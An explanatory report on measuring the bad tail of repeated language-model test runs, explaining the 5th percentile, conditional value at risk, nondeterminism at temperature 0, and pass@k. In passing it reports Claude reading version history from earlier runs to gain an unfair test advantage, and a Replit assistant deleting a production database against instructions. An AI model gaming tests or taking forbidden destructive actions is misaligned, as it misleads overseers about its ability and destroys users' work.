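# Tail-risk measures for repeated language model runs: the 5th percentile and conditional value at risk

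## Why the same model scores differently each time, and what a mean leaves out

A tail-risk measure describes the bad end of a range of outcomes. Banks use such measures to estimate how much a portfolio might lose on its worst days. They are also useful for testing language models, because a model that attempts the same task many times gets varying results. The mean, the usual summary of those results, can be identical for a steady model and for one that occasionally fails badly. Two measures can help distinguish them: the 5th-percentile score, which is the cutoff for the worst 5% of attempts, and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average score within that worst 5%.

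### Runs, scores and score distributions

A run is one complete attempt by a model at a task, from a fresh start. It may be a single answer from a chatbot, or hundreds of actions by an agent, which is a language model with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another language model, then scores the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, calls a run a "trial" and separates what an agent writes from what it achieves. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

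When a model repeats the task many times, its scores form a score distribution, a record of how often each score occurs. The lower tail is the worst-scoring part of the distribution.

A pass/fail score is 1 or 0. Many coding benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) use pass/fail scores. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from popular Python projects, a run passes only if the agent's change fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. A graded score lies on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 100, and allows partial credit. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund, which is still better than failing immediately. An open-ended score, such as the money an agent earns in a simulated business, has no upper limit. It may also have no lower limit if the agent can run up debts.

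Whether a run gets a graded score or a pass/fail one is partly the tester's choice. Anthropic describes graders that add up several weighted checks and pass a run only if the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 70, a run that scores 65 and a run that scores 5 are both recorded as 0.

### Why runs differ

The most familiar cause is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If token i has logit yᵢ, its probability is

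pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Take two candidates with logits of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the stronger candidate has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 it has 88%, and as the temperature approaches 0 its probability approaches 100%. Software treats a temperature of exactly 0 as an instruction to pick the most probable token every time, a method known as greedy decoding.

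One different random draw can change a whole run, since every later token depends on the ones before it. An agent that opens a different file first may produce a different repair. Testers can limit this variation by setting the temperature to 0, or by fixing the seed, the starting number from which the software generates its random draws. But some models no longer let users control the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, notes that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sets. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models* posted an error message showing that one GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1.

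Runs can differ even at temperature 0. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In an extreme case, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Computing a logit takes an enormous number of additions. When two tokens have nearly equal logits, a difference in the last digits can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other token.

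In September 2025, Horace He argued in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that when a language model generates text, the order of additions can change between identical requests because the batch size changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on how many requests there are. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the output looks random to them. A common alternative explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives exactly the same answer each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed controls the randomness of sampling, but testers need different server software to remove the effect of batching.

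Horace He requested 1,000 answers from Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download, using the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When he used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest deterministic version took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software finished in 26.

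Rounding differences sometimes change only the wording of an answer, but they can also change a model's score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. In a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, varied by less than 2 points even in the 16-bit format. Long reasoning gives rounding errors more chances to change a token, and leaves more text afterwards in which the answers can diverge. The 9-point figure is probably near the high end, though, because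 AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth more than 3 points, and the experiment changed the hardware as well as the batch size.

Rounding also matters above temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found in experiments that it barely changes token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. As recently as November 2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* described prompts that yield different tokens at temperature 0 depending on whether the server handles them alone or in a batch.

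An agent's score can also vary with its environment, since a tool may time out or a web search may return different pages on different days. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had fewer timeouts and errors in version 4.0 than in version 3.0 after its maintainers recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits. Graders that are language models can also vary in how they score the same answer.

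Some of these causes affect many runs at once. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and shared memory limits can make the results of runs that should be separate depend on each other. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier runs. If ten runs fail because one machine ran short of memory, a tester who counts them as ten independent failures will misjudge how often the agent fails.

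### Ten runs at temperature 0

Many people use language models through a company's servers, where they control neither the hardware nor how requests are batched. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, measured how much scores vary between runs under those conditions. In February 2025 they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral-8x7B. The eight tasks came from two standard benchmarks, and each had 100 to 282 multiple-choice questions on a subject such as college mathematics, accounting or European history. They set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed, and ran every model on every task ten times, both with and without worked examples in the prompt.

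Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and the worst of ten runs. The study also reports a gap of up to 70% between "best possible" and "worst possible" performance. For the best possible score, the researchers counted a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and for the worst possible score, only if all ten did. No single run scored as high or as low as these figures. On college mathematics, Mixtral's best possible score was 75% and its worst possible score was 3%, while its median run scored 31.5%.

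This construction produces large gaps by design. If a model had an even chance of answering each question correctly, then over ten independent runs it would get almost every question right at least once and wrong at least once. The gap would be close to 100 points, even though every actual run would score around 50%. The gap reflects how many individual questions flip between right and wrong across runs. Mixtral gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 7% of the college mathematics questions. GPT-4o did so on 50% of them, but on 99.6% of the questions in a navigation task, so a model that is stable on one task may be unstable on another.

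Atil and colleagues also ran GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B 20 times each on college mathematics and found that the accuracies did not follow a bell curve. Twenty runs is a small sample for judging the shape of a distribution, but the result is a reason to be wary of estimating the lower tail from the mean and standard deviation alone.

When they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the variation disappeared, which fits the batching explanation. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) similarly found that a small Llama model on a single computer gave repeatable answers with a fixed seed, but no setting made all six of the models it tested repeatable. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, so the 15-point figure is better evidence that the variation exists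 than of its size today. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that coding agents also vary at temperature 0.

### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

The 15-point and 70-point figures come from the same runs, but they differ because the first compares scores on whole tests and the second depends on results for individual questions. Repeated testing yields three distributions, and "the worst 5%" means something different in each.

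A person about to hand a task to an agent can use the scores from many runs of that task to judge how the next run might turn out and how bad it could be.

A task success rate is the share of runs that pass on one task. It may be 90% on one task and 50% on another. The lower end of the distribution of these rates across a benchmark shows which tasks are hard for the system, and may have little to do with bad luck.

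A whole-benchmark score is the average over all tasks when the model attempts each one once. In Blackwell and colleagues' notation, with q tasks and Xᵢⱼ as the score on task i in repeat j, the whole-benchmark score for repeat j is

x̄ⱼ = (1/q) Σᵢ Xᵢⱼ

The spread of x̄₁, x̄₂ and so on shows how far a published score might move if someone repeated the test. Leaderboards often reduce this variation by averaging. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Terminal-Bench scores are generally averages over several repeats of the whole set.

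Imagine two agents on a benchmark of 100 pass/fail tasks. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of passing each task on any run. The predictable agent always passes the same 90 tasks and fails the other 10.

| Distribution | Question it answers | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of one task | How might the next run of this task turn out? | 9 passes in 10, whatever the task | The same result every time |
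| Task success rates | On which tasks is the agent weak? | 90% on all 100 tasks | 100% on 90 tasks, 0% on 10 |
| Whole-benchmark scores | How far would the published score move on a repeat? | Around 90, with a standard deviation of 3 | Exactly 90 every time |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of a score into the variance between tasks, which arises because some are harder than others, and the average variance between runs of the same task. Both agents have a total variance of 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1), but all of it is between runs for the erratic agent and between tasks for the predictable one. A single pass through the benchmark cannot distinguish the two agents. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, variation between runs typically adds more noise to the difference between their scores than the choice of questions does.

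A steady score on a whole benchmark is also no evidence that any single answer is steady, because luck on one task can offset luck on another. Blackwell and colleagues found that at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, testers rarely needed more than three repeats to predict the average score to within a range of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their larger benchmark had 5,760 questions, enough that even a model that tossed a coin for every answer would get a score with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points.

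### What a mean leaves out

The mean is the right summary for someone who cares only about the total over many runs. It is not enough when one bad run can do damage that the good runs do not repair. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. Average accuracy also counts a formatting error and the deletion of files equally, though they differ greatly in severity, meaning the harm a failed run causes. In one of their examples, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

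Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They deliberately left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still score well on average.

Averaging graded scores on a single task loses information in the same way. Suppose four agents, A to D, each attempt one task 100 times, and a grader scores every run from 0 to 100. Their score distributions differ, but all four have a mean of 72.

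| Agent | Scores over 100 runs | Sum of scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 in 50 runs, 74 in 50 runs | 3,500 + 3,700 = 7,200 | 72 |
| B | 75 in 96 runs, 0 in 4 runs | 7,200 + 0 = 7,200 | 72 |
| C | 75 in 90 runs, 45 in 10 runs | 6,750 + 450 = 7,200 | 72 |
| D | 75 in 95 runs, 15 in 5 runs | 7,125 + 75 = 7,200 | 72 |

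## What the 5th percentile and CVaR each measure, and what each misses

Both tail measures for agents A to D use the lowest five of each agent's 100 scores. The 5th percentile is the highest of those five scores, and CVaR is their average.

| Agent | Lowest five scores | 5th percentile | CVaR | Standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 2.0 | 70 |
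| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 75 | 75 | 15 | 14.7 | 0 |
| C | 45, 45, 45, 45, 45 | 45 | 45 | 9.0 | 45 |
| D | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 15 | 13.1 | 15 |

B has the best 5th percentile of the four but is tied for the worst CVaR. Its four zeros make up slightly less than 5% of its runs, so they don't affect its 5th percentile.

### The two definitions

Let X be the score of a run and α the tail level, here 0.05. The 5th percentile is the lowest score x for which

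P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

For agent B, P(X ≤ 0) is 0.04, which is below 0.05, so the 5th percentile is the next score up, 75. At least 95% of runs score at the 5th percentile or above, so it is useful to someone who wants to know what score to count on 19 times out of 20.

CVaR is the average of all the percentiles from the 0th to the 5th. If q(u) is the percentile at level u, then

CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

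B's percentiles are 0 up to the 4% level and 75 from there to the 5% level, so its CVaR is (4 × 0 + 1 × 75) / 5 = 15. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the average of the worst 5% of a sample converges to the distribution's CVaR as the sample grows, whatever the distribution's shape. If 5% of the runs is not a whole number, one run counts in part. With 30 runs, the worst 5% is 1.5 runs, so a tester adds the lowest score to half of the second lowest and divides by 1.5.

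D's 5th percentile depends on the definition used. Exactly 5% of D's runs score 15, so the definition above gives 15. Acerbi and Tasche call this the "lower quantile" and distinguish it from the "upper quantile", the lowest score x for which P(X ≤ x) is strictly greater than α. D's upper quantile is 75. NumPy, a widely used Python library, interpolates between the fifth and sixth lowest scores by default and gives 72. If D's true chance of scoring 15 were exactly 5%, its sample percentile would keep returning to both 15 and 75 no matter how many runs were added. D's CVaR is 15 under all of these conventions.

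### The same measures in finance

Both measures come from finance, where analysts usually measure losses instead of scores. Value at risk is the 5th percentile with its sign reversed. If an agent that runs a simulated shop has a 5th percentile of −$200, its value at risk is $200. CVaR's sign is also reversed, so a high CVaR is bad in a finance paper but good when it is calculated from scores where higher is better. Finance papers also tend to use a 95% confidence level where this report uses a 5% tail level.

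"Expected shortfall" and "average value at risk" usually mean the same thing as CVaR. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) also lists "tail conditional expectation" as a name for it, but some writers define that term in a way that gives a different answer when scores tie.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe value at risk as the minimum loss in the worst 5% of cases and expected shortfall as the expected loss in those cases. They thought it strange that risk managers asked most often for the minimum loss, since it's easy to invent portfolios with the same value at risk and very different losses beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, similarly objected that value at risk is only a lower bound on the losses in the tail and so is biased towards optimism.

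This matters when developers use a measure as a target. Suppose a developer modifies agent C, which scores 45 in ten of its 100 runs, so that six of those ten runs score 75 and the other four score 0. This gives it the same scores as B. Its mean is still 72 and its CVaR falls from 45 to 15, but its 5th percentile rises from 45 to 75, so the change looks like a large improvement in reliability to a developer who targets the 5th percentile.

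CVaR has a similar weakness inside the tail, because it is a mean. B's lowest five scores and D's lowest five both add up to 75, so the two agents have the same CVaR, though only B ever scores 0. If a score of 15 means a poor report and 0 means a deleted database, a user should strongly prefer D. One remedy is to also calculate CVaR at a smaller tail level, such as 1%, where B's CVaR is 0 and D's is 15. Another is to change the scoring so that the gap between 15 and 0 reflects the difference in severity.

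### Why ties cause errors

A common shortcut is to average every score at or below the 5th percentile. This gives the right CVaR for A, C and D. But B's 5th percentile is 75, and all 100 of its runs score 75 or less, so the shortcut gives B's mean, 72, which would rank B first.

Averaging only the scores strictly below the percentile doesn't work either. For B, this averages four runs instead of five and gives 0. For the other three agents, the average is undefined because none of them has a run below its 5th percentile.

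The correct value for B lies between the two. Of the 96 runs that score 75, only one belongs to the worst five, so the CVaR is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 75 = 15. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe this as splitting the "atom" of probability at the percentile, an atom being a single value that has a positive probability. If q is the 5th percentile, the general formula is

CVaR = [E(X · 1{X ≤ q}) − q · (P(X ≤ q) − α)] / α

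Here E is the expected value, and 1{X ≤ q} equals 1 for a run at or below the percentile and 0 otherwise. The second term removes the surplus runs. For B, the formula gives (72 − 75 × 0.95) / 0.05 = 15.

Acerbi and Tasche also showed that the shortcut fails exactly when more than 5% of runs score at or below the percentile and a score below the percentile is possible. This cannot happen with a continuous quantity, such as a return measured to many decimal places, because ties have zero probability. It happens easily with test scores, because a grader with a few checks can produce only a few different totals, and a pass/fail grader only two.

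### CVaR as the solution to a maximisation problem

CVaR can also be calculated without finding the percentile first:

CVaR = max over c of [ c − E(max(c − X, 0)) / α ]

The number c is a trial cutoff. The term max(c − X, 0) is the number of points by which a run falls short of c, and it is zero for a run that reaches c. The formula takes the average shortfall, multiplies it by 20 (which is 1/0.05), and subtracts the result from c. These are the values for B and D at several trial cutoffs:

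| Trial cutoff c | Value for B | Value for D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 3 | 15 |
| 45 | 9 | 15 |
| 75 | 15 | 15 |
| 80 | −80 | −80 |

The largest value in each column is the agent's CVaR, and it occurs when c is at the 5th percentile. Raising c by one point raises the first term by 1 and the penalty by 20 times the share of runs below c. The penalty therefore grows more slowly than the first term while fewer than 5% of runs are below c, and faster once more than 5% are. For D, exactly 5% of runs are below every cutoff between 15 and 75, so the value stays at 15 throughout that range. The ends of the range are D's lower and upper quantiles.

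Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced the formula for losses in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999). They minimised c + E(max(L − c, 0)) / (1 − β) over c, where L is the loss and β is the confidence level. Their first proof assumed a continuous distribution, and their 2002 paper extended it to distributions with ties.

The formula was meant for choosing portfolios. Value at risk is hard to optimise because it can have many local minima that are not the global minimum as an investor varies the mix of assets. The formula is convex if the loss is a convex function of the mix, so any local minimum is also the global one. An investor can search for the portfolio and the cutoff together, and with a finite sample of possible returns the search becomes a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Testers who only want to summarise 100 finished runs can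 sort them instead. The formula is more useful to someone adjusting a system to raise its CVaR.

### Comparison with the standard deviation and the minimum

On the data for A to D, the standard deviation and the minimum both rank the agents A, C, D, B, which separates B from D and is more sensible than the order the 5th percentile gives. But each measure has a serious problem of its own.

Unusually good runs raise the standard deviation just as unusually bad ones do. An agent E that scores 69 in 90 runs and 99 in the other ten has a mean of 72 and a standard deviation of 9, the same as C. But E never scores below 69, while C scores 45 in a tenth of its runs, so their CVaRs are 69 and 45. A low standard deviation is also no evidence of good work, since an agent that scores 0 every time has a standard deviation of 0.

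Some testers estimate the lower tail from the mean and standard deviation by assuming that scores follow a bell curve, which puts the 5th percentile 1.64 standard deviations below the mean and CVaR 2.06 below it. For agent B this would give a 5th percentile of 48 and a CVaR of 42, but the true values are 75 and 15. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that for bell-shaped losses and a fixed average return, minimising value at risk, CVaR or variance leads to the same portfolio. The choice of measure matters because many distributions are not bell-shaped, and Atil and colleagues' repeated runs of GPT-4o and Llama suggest that language model scores can also depart from a bell curve.

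The problem with the minimum is that it depends on the number of runs. An agent with B's 4% chance of scoring 0 has a 66% chance of avoiding a zero in ten runs, but only a 2% chance in 100. A tester who makes more runs will therefore usually report a worse minimum for the same agent. CVaR at a fixed tail level covers the same share of runs in every test, although estimates from small samples can be far off. The two measures are equal when the tail contains a single run, so the minimum of 20 runs is also the sample's CVaR at 5%.

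### Coherence

In the late 1990s, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that any sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Their work started the theory of risk measures that Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, survey. Let ρ(X) be the risk of a position whose profit is X, with a higher ρ meaning more risk. In the form that Acerbi and Tasche use, the properties are:

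- Monotonicity: if X is never negative, then ρ(X) ≤ 0. A position that cannot lose money has no positive risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Two positions held together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hX) = hρ(X) for any h > 0. Doubling a position doubles its risk.
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + a) = ρ(X) − a. Adding a certain $100 reduces the risk by $100.

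The last two properties are positive homogeneity and translation invariance. Positive homogeneity requires CVaR to become 100 times as large if a grader switches from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 100. Translation invariance means that if every run gains 5 points, CVaR should also rise by 5. The 5th percentile has both properties too. The standard deviation lacks translation invariance because it stays the same when every score rises by the same amount.

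Value at risk has every property except subadditivity. Suppose a system has two independent components, each of which loses 100 points with a probability of 4% and otherwise loses nothing. For one component, the chance of a loss is below 5%, so its value at risk is 0. When the two run together, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%

This is above 5%, so the value at risk of the sum is 100, even though the value at risk of each part is 0.

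For CVaR, the worst 5% of cases for a single component consists of a 4% chance of losing 100 and a further 1% in which it loses nothing. The average loss is 80. For the sum, both components fail with a probability of 0.16%, which costs 200, and the remaining 4.84% of the tail costs 100. The CVaR is

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2

This is less than 80 + 80 = 160, as subadditivity requires.

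| Measure, as a loss at the 5% tail level | One component | Sum of the separate figures | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |
| Average of all losses at or above value at risk | 4 | 8 | 102.0 |

The last row is the shortcut from the discussion of ties, and it also fails. In a similar example with two risky bonds that never default at the same time, Acerbi and Tasche found that both value at risk and the shortcut violated subadditivity.

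The proof that CVaR always passes is short when the data are a finite sample. Acerbi and Tasche imagine observing both components on the same n days and picking the worst 5% of days for the combined result. The average combined loss on those days is the first component's average loss plus the second's. Each component's average loss on those days is at most its average over its own worst 5% of days, which are by definition the days with its largest losses. The combined CVaR is therefore at most the sum of the two components' CVaRs. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, had already given a general proof that does not rely on a sample.

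Subadditivity matters to a bank because a regulator may set capital requirements branch by branch. If value at risk determines how much each branch must hold, every branch can meet its requirement while the bank as a whole has too little capital. A company that uses several agents can have the same problem. If it checks two agents separately against a 5% limit, it may find no tail loss in either, though at least one of them loses 100 points on about one day in 13. A manager could also hide a risk by dividing it into parts that each fall below the tail level.

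Subadditivity is not much of a reason to choose CVaR when a tester compares two models on a single task, because no losses are being added. It also doesn't account for changes in how two things behave once they are combined. Merging two banks can expose each to the other's failures, and two agents that share a file system can damage each other's work. Subadditivity applies to the losses the components produce when combined, which testers may never see if they measure each agent alone.

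Many other measures are coherent, including the largest possible loss, which is usually too pessimistic to be useful. According to *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002), CVaR is the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses and never falls below value at risk. In that sense, it is the least pessimistic way to correct value at risk's lack of coherence.

### Why bank regulators changed measures

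In its January 2016 rules on market risk, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, replaced value at risk at a tail level of 1% with expected shortfall at 2.5%. Its main reason was that value at risk does not reflect the size of losses beyond the cutoff, a weakness that had become obvious in the 2008 financial crisis. For a bell curve the two measures are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations from the mean, so the change matters most for portfolios with unusually heavy tails. The Committee kept value at risk for backtesting, checking a bank's forecasts against what later happened.

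### Sensitivity to outliers

Some statisticians see CVaR's dependence on the most extreme results as a defect. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo studied how much a small change in the data shifts a risk estimate in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (2010). They found that estimates of CVaR from past data are less robust than estimates of value at risk, and that robustness and subadditivity conflict.

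The effect is easy to see with open-ended scores. Suppose an agent runs a simulated business 100 times, and in its worst run it loses $10,000 instead of breaking even. Its CVaR falls by $2,000, because the worst run is one of the five runs in the tail, but its 5th percentile doesn't change. If a bug in the simulator caused the loss, one faulty record makes the agent look much riskier under CVaR.

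If a loss was genuine, a tail measure should register it, and a measure that stays the same is robust only because it omits information the user needs. If a run looks suspicious, testers can often read its record to find out whether the agent or the grader was at fault. A scale with fixed ends also limits how much one run can affect CVaR. With 100 runs scored from 0 to 100, changing one run can move CVaR by at most 20 points.

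A single run can also change the percentile sharply. If one of D's five bad runs had scored 75 instead of 15, its 5th percentile would have jumped from 15 to 75, while its CVaR would have risen only from 15 to 27. Raising the tail level from 4% to 5% has a similar effect on agent B, whose percentile goes from 0 to 75 and whose CVaR goes from 0 to 15. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR always changes continuously with the tail level. The percentile is most stable when many different scores lie close to it, and least stable when it is next to a gap in the scores, as there often is between an agent's successes and its failures.

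The objection is strongest when scores have no lower limit and the records are unreliable. It then makes sense to report both measures, along with the worst runs.

### Elicitability

Another objection concerns forecasts. A statistic is elicitable if, under some penalty rule, a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting the statistic's true value. The mean is elicitable because the squared error between the forecast and the outcome is such a penalty.

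The 5th percentile is elicitable too. The scoring rule gives a penalty of 0.05 for each point by which the actual score is above the forecast, and 0.95 for each point by which it is below. For agent C, whose true 5th percentile is 45, a forecast of 45 has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 0.9 × 30 = 1.35. The expected penalty is 0.95 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.85 for a forecast of 75, and 0.05 × 72 = 3.6 for a forecast of 0. This rule can therefore be used to compare rival forecasts of the 5th percentile and see over time whose are best.

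*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) showed that no such rule exists for CVaR. An example shows why. Agent B and an agent that always scores 15 both have a CVaR of 15. If a coin toss decides before each run which of the two does the task, the scores are 0 in 2% of runs, 15 in 50% and 75 in 48%. The worst 5% of runs are then the 2% that score 0 and another 3% that score 15, so the CVaR is 9.

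Suppose a penalty rule always gave the true CVaR the lowest expected penalty. A forecast of 15 would then have the lowest expected penalty for each of the two agents. When a coin toss chooses between the agents, a forecast's expected penalty is the average of its expected penalties for the two, so 15 would still have the lowest. But the true CVaR is now 9, so the rule would give the lowest expected penalty to the wrong forecast.

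Fissler and Ziegel (2016) showed in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that CVaR and the percentile are elicitable as a pair, so a penalty rule can score forecasts of both numbers together. The maximisation formula helps explain why. Once c is set to the true percentile, CVaR is the mean of c − max(c − X, 0) / α, and forecasts of a mean are easy to score.

The problem arises when someone compares competing forecasts of an agent's CVaR, so it doesn't affect a tester who runs an agent many times and calculates CVaR from the scores.

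### Stochastic dominance

All of these calculations need a tail level, and 5% is a convention. Stochastic dominance avoids the choice by comparing two distributions at every level. One distribution has second-order stochastic dominance over another if its CVaR is at least as high at every tail level from 0 to 100%, and higher at some level. First-order dominance is stricter and requires every percentile to be at least as high.

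At a tail level of 100%, CVaR is simply the mean, so the agents A to D are level there. At lower levels they separate:

| Tail level | A | C | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| 5% | 70 | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| 10% | 70 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 50% | 70 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 100% | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

At every level in the table, and at all the levels between them, A's figure is never lower than C's, C's is never lower than D's, and D's is never lower than B's. A therefore dominates C, C dominates D, and D dominates B. The 5th percentile ranks B first, although all the other agents dominate it.

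Agent A second-order dominates agent B exactly when A is at least as good as B for everyone who prefers higher scores and values each extra point no more than the one before. This includes people who care only about the mean and people who worry a lot about bad runs, though they may disagree about how much better A is.

CVaR at a single tail level never reverses a dominance ranking, though it can produce a tie, as it does for B and D at 5%. But a higher CVaR at 5% is not enough to establish dominance. For example, an agent F that scores 60 every time has a CVaR of 60 at every tail level. B's CVaR is below 60 at tail levels under 20% and above 60 at levels over 20%, so neither agent dominates the other. Studies that rank language models by stochastic dominance must handle such pairs, where the better choice depends on how much a user wants to avoid a score of 0.

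## What happens when a run can only pass or fail

Agents A to D had graded scores. With pass/fail scores, an agent that fails a share f of its runs has a mean score of 1 − f, and f also determines both tail measures.

The 5th percentile must be 0 or 1, because those are the only possible scores. The probability that a run fails, P(X ≤ 0), is f, so the 5th percentile is 0 if f is at least 5% and 1 if f is below 5%.

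If f is 5% or more, the worst 5% of runs are all failures and CVaR is 0. If f is smaller, the worst 5% contains every failure, and passes fill the remaining share, α − f. CVaR is then (α − f)/α. Both cases fit in one formula:

CVaR = max(0, 1 − f/α)

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) derives the same result from the maximisation formula. With pass/fail scores, the quantity to maximise is made up of three straight lines when plotted against the trial cutoff c. It rises until c reaches 0, has a slope of 1 − f/α between 0 and 1, and falls above 1. The maximum is therefore either 0, at c = 0, or 1 − f/α, at c = 1.

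| Failure rate f | Mean | 5th percentile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

For pass/fail runs, the mean determines both the 5th percentile and CVaR, so neither adds information. They can also lose information. An agent that fails 5% of its runs and an agent that fails all of them both have a CVaR of 0. When the failure rate is below 5%, CVaR falls 20 times as fast as the mean. A rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% lowers the mean by 0.01 and CVaR by 0.2, which looks more serious but reflects the same change.

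When a run can only pass or fail, the failure rate f determines the whole distribution, so no other risk measure adds information. The variance, for example, is f(1 − f). An agent with a lower failure rate scores at least as well at every percentile as one with a higher rate, so neither the 5th percentile nor conditional value at risk can reverse their ranking by mean.

Researchers who train classifiers face the same problem. According to *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), a classifier with the lowest possible error rate also has the best possible CVaR, so training for CVaR on right-or-wrong scores gains nothing. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) adds that if every available model's error rate is above the tail level, they all have the same CVaR, so they all count as optimal.

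The failure rate itself depends on the pass threshold. These are the failure rates of agents A to D at three thresholds:

| Score needed to pass | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| 70 | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| 75 | 100% | 4% | 10% | 5% |

Agent A, the steadiest, passes every run at a threshold of 70 and none at 75. C has a much better CVaR than B on graded scores, but C fails more than twice as often as B at a threshold of 70.

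### Pass@k and pass^k

Testers can recover some information by running each task several times and keeping the results for each task separate. Two measures are common. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs pass. If a task has a success rate of p and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

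pass^k = p^k

The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. If each run succeeds 75% of the time, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent, such as those that deal with customers.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k well known, and credits a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues for it. The 2021 paper used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote short programs. Automatic tests can pick out a correct program, so it makes sense to generate many and keep one that works.

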